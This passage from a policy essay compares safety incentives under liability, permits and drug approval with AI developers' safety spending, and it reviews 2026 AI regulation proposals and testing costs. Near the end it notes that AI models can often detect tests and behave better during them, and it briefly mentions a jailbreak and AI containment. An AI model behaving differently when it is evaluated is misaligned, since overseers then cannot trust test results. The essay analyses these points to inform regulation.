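The study counts implant patents of every kind, so it can't show how many safety inventions were lost or how many patients avoided a bad implant. But it shows why liability doesn't always encourage safety. DuPont didn't design the jaw joint and could do little to make it safer, and its sales to Vitek totaled only a few thousand dollars, so it made sense for DuPont to leave the market. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where start-ups also depend on large suppliers.

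Other studies have found that liability encourages research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, though this was only a correlation. Galasso and Luo found that companies patented fewer medical devices in states that had made it harder to sue doctors, presumably because doctors there had less reason to pay for safer equipment. Actual lawsuits seem to have mixed effects. Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that device companies launched fewer new products in categories with lawsuits, even if they had not been sued themselves, but did not patent less.

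Liability therefore seems most likely to produce safety inventions when the company that would have to pay can also make the product safer and earns enough from it to stay in the market.

### Cheaper scrubbers, then cleaner ones

Coal-fired power plants can use a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. From the late 1970s, American law required most new coal plants to install one that removed 90% of the gas, or 70% if the plant's emissions were already low. In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with tradable permits. From 1995 the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and a plant that emitted less than its allowance could sell its spare permits.

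Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that patents for controlling sulphur dioxide peaked before 1990 and did not recover afterwards, although economists had predicted that permits would lead to more invention. To see what the patents had achieved, he compared them with the performance of 180 scrubbers.

Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run. The average patent saved about $4,000 a year per scrubber (in 1982 dollars) four years after it was granted. With about 71 patents a year, each year's inventions saved nearly a tenth of the $3 million that a scrubber typically cost to run. But these pre-1990 patents had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide the scrubbers removed. Patents from the 1990s also lowered costs, and each year's inventions raised the removal rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

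The scrubbers that plants installed show the same change. Of 41 built under the 90% rule, 18 removed exactly 90% and only 7 removed more. Nearly all of the 16 that removed less were at plants that qualified for the 70% limit. Of 26 built in the 1990s outside the 90% rule, 19 removed at least 95%. A scrubber that removes 95% lets out half as much gas as one that removes 90%.

The two periods differ in other ways. In the 1990s, plants could also switch to low-sulphur coal, which had become much cheaper, so the plants that still installed scrubbers may have been those with the most to gain from effective scrubbers. Popp allowed for the price of low-sulphur coal, but that may not fully correct for this difference. Even so, it is hard to explain why so many scrubbers removed exactly 90% while the law required it, unless the law was the reason.

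Companies used their inventions to meet the standard more cheaply, as in the earlier made-up example of a fixed pass mark. The fixed rule was still valuable, because it made plants install scrubbers at all. Hounshell and co-authors found that inventors in Japan, Germany and the United States developed technology to control nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, only after governments had imposed strict rules.

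### Tests of the Porter hypothesis

Popp studied one technology, but many economists have tested the Porter hypothesis across whole industries and countries. Jaffe and Palmer tested it in manufacturing, in the same study that distinguished versions of the hypothesis. When an industry's spending on compliance rose, its spending on research later rose too, but they found little evidence that the industry produced more patents. They counted patents of all kinds, so an increase in inventions that reduce pollution could have been offset by a decrease in other inventions.

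Later studies have mostly counted environmental inventions, and they support the weak version, that regulation leads companies to invent ways of complying. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that regulation generally increased green innovation. The effect may be smaller than the combined results suggest, because having inventive green industries may make it easier for countries to pass strict laws. *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation* compared 1,276 estimates from 49 studies and found that their results differed partly because some ignored problems like this reverse causation.

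There is less agreement on which rules work best. Zhang and colleagues found support for the narrow version, that flexible rules encourage innovation, and so did Popp. But Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, describes international studies that found more green patents where governments relied on strict limits and other non-market rules, and no increase or even a decrease where they relied on market-based policies. Popp's results suggest caution about comparing rules by the number of patents, because there were more patents under the old scrubber rule than under the permits, but the patents under the permits did more to reduce pollution.

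The strong version, that innovation more than repays the cost of complying, has much weaker support. Across 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness, the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive results were more common for whole countries and regions than for individual companies. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) supports the strong version with data on countries' exports. A country could gain even if the regulated companies lost money, for example because other companies sold them the equipment they needed to comply.

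The weak version would be true even if every invention were like the early scrubber patents. So it supports Tegmark's claim that companies will invent something, but not the claim that their products will become safer than the rule requires.

### Comparing approval, lawsuits and publicity

| | Does it reward doing better than a set standard? | Does it act before anybody is harmed? | Does it work if the harm would exceed what the company owns? |
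|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Only if better results make approval more likely | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuits | Yes, if the company can't use compliance as a defence | Only if the company foresees the harm | Poorly |
| Publicity | Yes, if buyers can see the difference | Rarely | Partly, since the company can lose only its future sales |
| Fixed pollution limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tradable permits | Yes, for every ton | Yes | Mostly |

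Pollution permits are good at encouraging innovation, but they require harm that can be measured continuously, such as tons of sulphur dioxide emitted. They wouldn't work for a drug's undiscovered side effects.

Publicity works only if journalists notice the harm and buyers understand it. It may also direct research towards the wrong dangers. Galasso and Luo note in their study of scanners that people tend to overestimate rare risks that get a lot of coverage. Companies could therefore profit from fixing a minor but frightening problem while a more serious one went unreported.

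The threat of a lawsuit motivates a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets sells a product that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. By the formulas in the earlier example, a company that had to pay for all of that harm would spend about $35 million on safety. But this company can't lose more than $50 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000, and it would spend nothing. If it needed an approval worth $100 million, it would have reason to spend $35 million even if it had few assets, provided it could raise the money. Rogers found signs of this problem among device makers. After devices moved to Class I, a much higher share of lawsuits against small companies ended in bankruptcy.

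A government can combine approval with liability, so that a company has to pass a test before selling its product and still has a reason to prevent harms that the test missed. American law limits that liability for medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that FDA approval of a Class III device blocks many lawsuits under state law. A company with that protection has less reason to make its device safer than the FDA requires.

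For small companies, Rogers suggests compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for injuries could charge more for dangerous products and insist on precautions. This would work best for familiar products, because an insurer needs some idea of how likely an accident is and how much it would cost.

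## How much do AI developers spend on safety now?

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research budgets goes to safety. Tegmark's "maybe 1%" is a guess, and the few partial measurements are mostly higher. A tally of staff at four companies gives about 3%, and Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its research computing during one week in 2026. These figures measure different things, and neither is calculated like the drug companies' safety share, which was roughly 13% by the narrow definition.

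### Counting people

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a "rough estimate" of staffing at leading AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%.

Individual companies differ widely from the average. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 of these people and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat also points out that Olson doesn't disclose how she counted. The total depends on whether she included alignment researchers (who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), policy experts, or staff who deal with abusive users.

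Companies could settle this by publishing their own counts, but many don't answer questions about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) included a survey with a section on safety practices and teams. Five of the nine companies answered it: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. xAI did not, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

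Even an exact headcount wouldn't tell us what share of research goes to safety. The 11,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers, so safety staff must be a larger fraction of researchers than of all employees. If half of the employees worked in research, the 373 safety staff would be nearly 7% of them. The count also leaves out engineers who work on safety part of the time.

However, researchers are only part of the cost of AI research, which also requires many expensive chips. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing. If 5% of the researchers work on safety but they get only 1% of the computing, safety receives $50 million plus $40 million, or 1.8% of the total. A company could therefore have a respectable number of safety researchers and still spend a share of its budget on safety close to Tegmark's guess.

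### Counting papers

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure safety's share of AI companies' research from what they publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He found that safety's share of publications had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

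The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A commenter on Finke's post noted that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate blog, which the count missed. Finke suggested that the company's other teams may have become more vocal.

A more serious problem with counting publications is that AI companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, but lose little by publishing safety research. If a company has 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 8 of the others, half of its publications are about safety, although only a tenth of its research is. The count is skewed the other way for Google DeepMind, which also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, so safety looks like a smaller part of its output. The count is therefore poor evidence of what companies spend on safety, though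 it is reasonable evidence of what they choose to publish.

### Counting computing time

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models, is a better measure because it is one of developers' largest costs and leaves records. OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

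OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all said the team never received close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said the shortage had ruled out the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

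One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with most of the promised amount in the fourth. (The last of these is a possible reading of the promise, not an estimate of what the team received.)

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had kept its promise by supplying a quarter of the promised amount each year, while its total compute doubled every year, the team's share of OpenAI's compute would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

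Superalignment had only about 25 people when it closed, and other teams at OpenAI also worked on safety, so we can't infer the whole company's safety spending from that team's allocation. The episode is better evidence about voluntary promises. OpenAI was embarrassed for breaking this one but faced no penalty, and it had defined the promise so loosely that outsiders would have struggled to check it.

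In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems took about 12%.

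This is the most useful figure available, but it covers one week at one company. A large training run that week would have lowered the share, and a round of safety tests before a release would have raised it. Anthropic also decided for itself what to count as safety. It plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can verify such figures, and it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

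Verification would be harder if companies had a reason to cheat. To verify a slowdown in AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log the chip-hours each piece of work uses, then sort the work into research that makes models more capable and everything else. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to evade, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. That might be enough to detect a large cut in capabilities research, such as the fall from 66% of compute to 20% in their example. But if the error is six percentage points, it is as large as the entire share that Anthropic reports for safety, so the system couldn't distinguish a company that spends 6% from one that spends almost nothing.

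### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before such a sale, describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally elect most of the board.

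So Anthropic treats safety as part of its appeal to investors, or at least as something they should know about before they buy. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that in the rest of the filing, the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who believed that would want very little money to move from capabilities to safety.

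Based on the filing, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. One per cent of that would be $8 billion, about fifteen times the average cost of developing a new drug, including the cost of failures. The commitments also cover serving customers, so this isn't a research budget. But a small share of an AI company's spending can be a lot of money, and the share alone doesn't show whether the company spends enough on safety.

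### Training that serves both safety and sales

A newly trained language model is good at continuing text but not at doing what a user asks. To turn it into a product, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. They might mark an answer down for ignoring the question, inventing a fact or explaining how to make a poison. Training on all of these judgments together makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

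This is a joint cost, like a clinic visit in a drug trial, and other work has the same problem. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from both criminals and competitors. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems measures a danger, but the result may also interest customers who want to find weaknesses in their own software.

We can apply the three definitions from the drug calculation to an imaginary AI developer with a research budget of $100:

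| Work | Budget | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work done only for safety | $6 | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Training to follow instructions and behave well | $24 | $0 | $8 (a third) | $24 |
| Tests of whether the model does its job | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| All other research and training | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $100 | $6 | $14 | $40 |

The first row uses Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of compute, not money, and may include some work that also helps sales. The other amounts are invented. If training to follow instructions cost $10, with other research making up the difference, the broad share would be 26%. At $40, it would be 56%.

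The corresponding shares for drug companies were about 13%, 38% and 87%. With these made-up numbers, the drug companies' share is two to three times the AI developer's under each definition. But comparing the broad share for drugs with the narrow share for AI gives a ratio of more than 14. Comparisons that put drug companies at 50–90% and AI companies at a few per cent make this mistake of mixing definitions.

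The narrow comparison doesn't clearly show that drug companies spend a larger share either. Under less generous assumptions, their share could be as low as 5%, slightly below Anthropic's. But Anthropic is probably not typical, since it has the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. If a less careful company really spends 1%, the drug industry's 13% is much higher.

A research budget also leaves out the sales a company gives up for safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused, partly over concerns about autonomous weapons, to allow unrestricted military use of its model. A company that holds back a dangerous model or limits who can use it may forgo far more revenue than it spends on safety research. Drug companies' research budgets similarly leave out the sales they lose when they delay or abandon a drug.

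### What rules and publicity have done so far

AI developers already face some legal pressure, though much less than drug companies. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and they can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315.

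According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several of the state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. This is not approval regulation, and the laws don't set a minimum for safety spending. No company has published spending figures from both before and after these laws, so we can't tell whether the laws raised the share spent on safety. But we can see what happened to the companies' published policies.

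Tegmark's Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and companies get credit on one indicator for answering its survey and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But seven outside experts assigned the grades, and the main findings about company policies don't depend on those two indicators.

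| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey | Safety framework | Pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Published and updated | Weakened or dropped |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Published and updated | Weakened or dropped |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Published and updated | Weakened or dropped |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Published and updated | Weakened or dropped |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes | None | – |
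| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | None | – |
| xAI | F | No | Published and updated | – |
| DeepSeek | F | No | None | – |
| Mistral | F | No | No full framework | – |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European regulatory deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the rules had some effect, but they can't be the whole explanation, because leading developers had already promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and their models were becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos model, for instance, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human guidance.

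Some of the new frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. A company can meet a requirement to publish a policy by writing a longer document, without closing these gaps.

Over the same period, four companies weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a limit they had set. Some now say their decision would depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each would act only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

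The companies' behaviour is roughly what we should expect if safety is expensive and they compete mainly on capability. Publishing a framework costs little and helps a company comply with the law. A company that paused alone could lose its position in the market, and no law required any of these companies to keep its promise. Their behaviour supports Javorsky's argument that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and it is evidence against the idea that AI companies are already competing to be the safest. A rule that applied to all of them could change their incentives.

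Mistral, the leading European developer, came last. The institute calls this "European dissonance", because the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety. But the AI Act also applies to American companies that offer models in Europe, so Mistral didn't necessarily face much stricter rules than Anthropic. The index also relies mainly on public information, and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so some of its low score may reflect secrecy. Europe's rules had not led Mistral to publish a full safety framework by June 2026, but its score doesn't show that the rules made the company less safe.

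The American companies are a slightly better comparison because they face many of the same laws. Since the previous index in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Companies can evidently still differ a lot under disclosure laws.

Developers also face growing pressure from lawsuits and government orders. Families have brought wrongful-death lawsuits claiming that chatbots made by companies such as OpenAI and Google encouraged users to harm themselves. The record of medical devices suggests that such lawsuits may lead the companies to fix that danger, but give them much less guidance about harms that have not yet happened. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order can be as costly as a refused approval, but unless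 the government explains in advance what would trigger one, a developer can't know which safety work would prevent it.

Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws but now argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to play a larger part.

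## What would mandatory testing make AI developers pay for?

Mandatory testing alone would probably raise safety's share of a large AI developer's research budget from 1% to about 4%, because most tests of AI models are cheap to repeat. To reach 30%, the rules would also have to make developers pay for something much more expensive, most plausibly research on problems nobody yet knows how to solve. None of the main proposals in the US Congress in late 2026 clearly does that.

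### Who would have to prove what

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, another transcript of his debate with Ball, Tegmark proposes sorting AI systems into four classes by risk. A translation program would face very light requirements because its worst mistake would probably just be embarrassing. Developers of systems in the higher classes would have to make a safety case, a quantified argument that the harm will stay acceptably small. Tegmark compares this to nuclear power. As he describes the law, a company must calculate that its reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years, but can choose any design that achieves this. He expects that nobody could yet make such a case for superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years. The top class would therefore be banned at first, until developers learned how to control such a system.

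Ball replied that aviation regulators check many specific things, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that its plane won't crash. AI has few agreed standards for such checks. He also feared that established industries would use a powerful regulator to block useful technology, for example by having it reject models that cause job losses.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, concluded that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest projects should need permission before a large training run and again before release. The first approval could be expensive if waiting for it left costly chips idle.

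In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal, he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to hire an independent evaluator and test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The framework does not specify whether an agency could stop a dangerous model itself or would have to ask a court.

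The main bill in the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House in July with co-sponsors from both parties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

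A developer could publish its test results when it released the model, so this isn't approval regulation. But the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company said the draft represented its June framework. But the framework would let the government act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the draft would require an imminent one.

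| Proposal | Who would assess the model | Who could stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | The developer makes a safety case to independent experts | The regulator, unless the case persuades it |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | An agency or a court, if the risk is significant or the developer skipped required steps |
| FRONTIER Act, July | For the largest developers, a licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
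| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, if the model imminently risks killing or seriously injuring over 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage |

The last entry's description of the judge's role relies partly on a cybersecurity newsletter, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5

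In May 2026 the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new AI models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected, citing the FDA as an example of what such a veto does. It pointed out that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number in testing had grown from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward. These figures don't show that the FDA had become slower, because human trials typically take about seven years and few of the extra drugs could have been ready for approval by 2025.

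On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't give specific details of the danger. The company understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It objected that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

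*Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that customers began to regain access on July 1.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, so its account doesn't settle whether the order was justified. But if the account is accurate, more safety work might not have prevented the order. Before the release, Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that probably no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to take a model off sale, spending another $1 billion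 on safety work would barely improve its chance of staying on sale, so the developer would have little reason to spend it.

Anthropic's October draft would replace such orders with a clearer process but would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the government might have less power to prevent a dangerous release under the draft than it has today. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar complaints from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also weaken the incentive to spend on safety, because a serious risk wouldn't block a release unless it was imminent.

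### What a share of 30% would mean

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $100 million (1%) on safety. If a rule raised the safety share to 30%, the developer could move money from other research, or it could keep its other research spending the same and add new money for safety. In the second case, if other research costs O and safety has to be a share s of the total, the developer must spend O × s/(1 − s) on safety.

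*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote an even higher share, at least a third of their AI research budgets, to safety and ethical use.

| | Safety | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $0.10bn | $9.90bn | $10.00bn |
| 30%, same total | $3.00bn (30 times as much) | $7.00bn (29% less) | $10.00bn |
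| 30%, other research unchanged | $4.24bn (42 times) | $9.90bn | $14.14bn |
| One third, same total | $3.33bn (33 times) | $6.67bn (33% less) | $10.00bn |
| One third, other research unchanged | $4.95bn (50 times) | $9.90bn | $14.85bn |

The increase depends heavily on how much a developer already spends on safety. One that spent 6%, as Anthropic estimated it did for one week's computing, would have to multiply its safety spending by five to reach 30% within the same budget, or by about seven if it didn't cut other research.

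### What would the tests cost?

Drug trials are expensive because every patient needs care and follow-up, often for years, and each new drug needs new patients. Once an AI developer has written an automated test, it can run the test on its next model for little more than the price of the computing. If a test has 1,000 questions, the model answers each with 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), and a million tokens cost $25, one run costs $250. Tests in which the model works for hours on a software project cost much more to run, but the developer can still reuse them.

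Other tests, such as human-uplift trials, require volunteers. Researchers give some of them access to a model and compare their progress on a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with that of volunteers who don't have the model. Such a trial involves some of the expense and delay of a drug trial. Researchers have to recruit volunteers, pay for laboratory space and wait weeks for results, and they may have to repeat the trial for a more capable model.

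The table shows the estimated cost of a year's testing for a developer that releases ten models. The amounts are assumptions, and most are meant to be generous. For example, the uplift trials cost about as much per person as Médecins Sans Frontières' tuberculosis trial did per patient, although the volunteers wouldn't need months of medical care.

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 50 versions of models at $1 million each | $50m |
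| Experts trying to break safeguards | 10 models, 5,000 hours each, at $400 an hour | $20m |
| Human-uplift trials | 10 trials with 200 people, at $70,000 a person | $140m |
| Outside evaluators | 200 people at $500,000 each | $100m |
| Total | | $310m |

If the developer added all of this to the $100 million it already spends on safety, safety would make up 4% of its research budget. If every item cost twice as much, the share would be about 7%. To reach 30% through testing alone, without cutting other research, the developer would have to spend more than 13 times the total in the table.

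It might also be hard to find 200 qualified evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and suggests government or pooled funding to build one. Pooled funding would also reduce the risk that developers will choose whichever evaluator asks the least of them. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

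The FRONTIER Act would make skipping the tests expensive, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Over a year, that is $365 million, slightly more than the cost of all the testing in the table. But for the largest developers, the fines in the bill's verification section are mostly for breaches of procedure, such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government. After a critical report, a developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the problems. Later regulations could force it to fix them, but the bill leaves those rules to the Commerce Department.

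### What else could absorb the money

**Security.** Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their models and training systems against outsiders and their own staff. This could be expensive, since people trying to steal a model may work for foreign governments, but a developer would pay for some of it anyway to keep its secrets from competitors. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants the act to also cover model containment, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

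The cost of monitoring for misuse grows with the number of users. If a developer spends $20 billion a year running its models for customers and monitoring adds 2%, monitoring costs $400 million a year. However, this is a cost of serving customers, so it might not raise safety's share of the research budget. Some of the cost may also be lost business. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says this policy carries real costs with customers.

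**Delay** could also be expensive. Customers began to regain access 19 days after Fable was suspended. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, 19 days without sales would cost about $520 million, five times the safety budget in our example. A six-month review would cost $5 billion. These lost sales wouldn't count as safety spending either, and waiting doesn't make a model safer. But a developer that stood to lose so much would have a strong incentive to invent faster tests, much as drug companies looked for a cheaper alternative to the dedicated heart trial.

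**Unsolved problems.** Research on how to control very capable AI could absorb billions of dollars, because researchers and computing are both expensive. After paying for the tests in the table, the developer that moved to 30% within the same budget would still have about $2.6 billion of new safety money. If each researcher cost $1 million a year and used $4 million of computing, the developer could hire about 520. That is more than the 373 people who Olson estimates work full-time on safety at four leading companies combined. The developer could hire fewer people by spending more of the money on AI systems that do research, but rapid growth could still waste a lot of it.

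A developer would have little reason to spend that much on research unless its models couldn't be approved without it. Tegmark's highest class might create that pressure, but American lawmakers have so far preferred milder rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's review of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. A similar federal law would mostly make leading developers pay for work they already do.

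### A spending quota or a safety standard?

Lawmakers could instead require the spending directly. A one-third quota would make a developer spend $1 on safety for every $2 it spent on other research. It would work like a 50% tax on other research, except that the developer would keep the money and have to spend it on safety. This would help when nobody can measure the danger well, because it would fund research that might not improve any test result for years. A one-third quota might also be easier to check than a smaller one. The compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose are too imprecise to verify a 6% share, but an inspector could use them to spot a developer that fell far short of a third. The inspector would still have to decide what counted as safety.

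That decision could make the quota ineffective. Under the broad definition, the imaginary developer in the previous section already spent 40% of its budget on safety, so it could meet a one-third quota without doing anything new.

A quota could also penalise a company for a useful invention. In the earlier worked example, a better method halved the remaining danger but reduced the safety share from 43% to 32%. Under a one-third quota, the company would have to spend another $8 million on safety work, whether or not that work did any good.

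A performance standard avoids both problems because it specifies only the required result. Under the FRONTIER Act, which takes this approach, precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill would also reduce the risk that outdated tests would stay in use, since each verifier would propose its own methods and lose its licence if those methods became obsolete.

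But the standard might require little safety from a very useful model. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $5 billion to the public, but the developer would gain nothing under this test, because the model already passes. A fixed limit on the risk, like the one Tegmark describes for reactors, would at least require the same level of safety however profitable the model was.

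Either standard would require somebody to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure the risks or who would assess them.

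## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI break down?

The comparison breaks down most seriously in testing, because an AI model, unlike a drug, can often detect that it is being tested and may behave better when it does. AI developers also sell models with no single stated use, and these models can do harm before they go on sale. In some ways AI suits approval regulation better than drugs do, mainly because many AI tests take days rather than years.

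The table lists six conditions that helped drug regulation work as well as it did.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can measure the harm | Yes for common side effects, often not for rare or unexpected ones | Yes for many everyday failures, no for catastrophes |
| The product has a defined use | Yes, the label states the disease and the dose | No |
| The product can't recognise the test | Yes | Often not |
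| Exclusivity repays the cost of testing | Yes, usually for years | No, only a lead of some months |
| Danger to the public begins at sale | Mostly | No |
| The regulator can judge the evidence | Mostly, after decades of practice | Not yet |

### A harm to measure and a use to test

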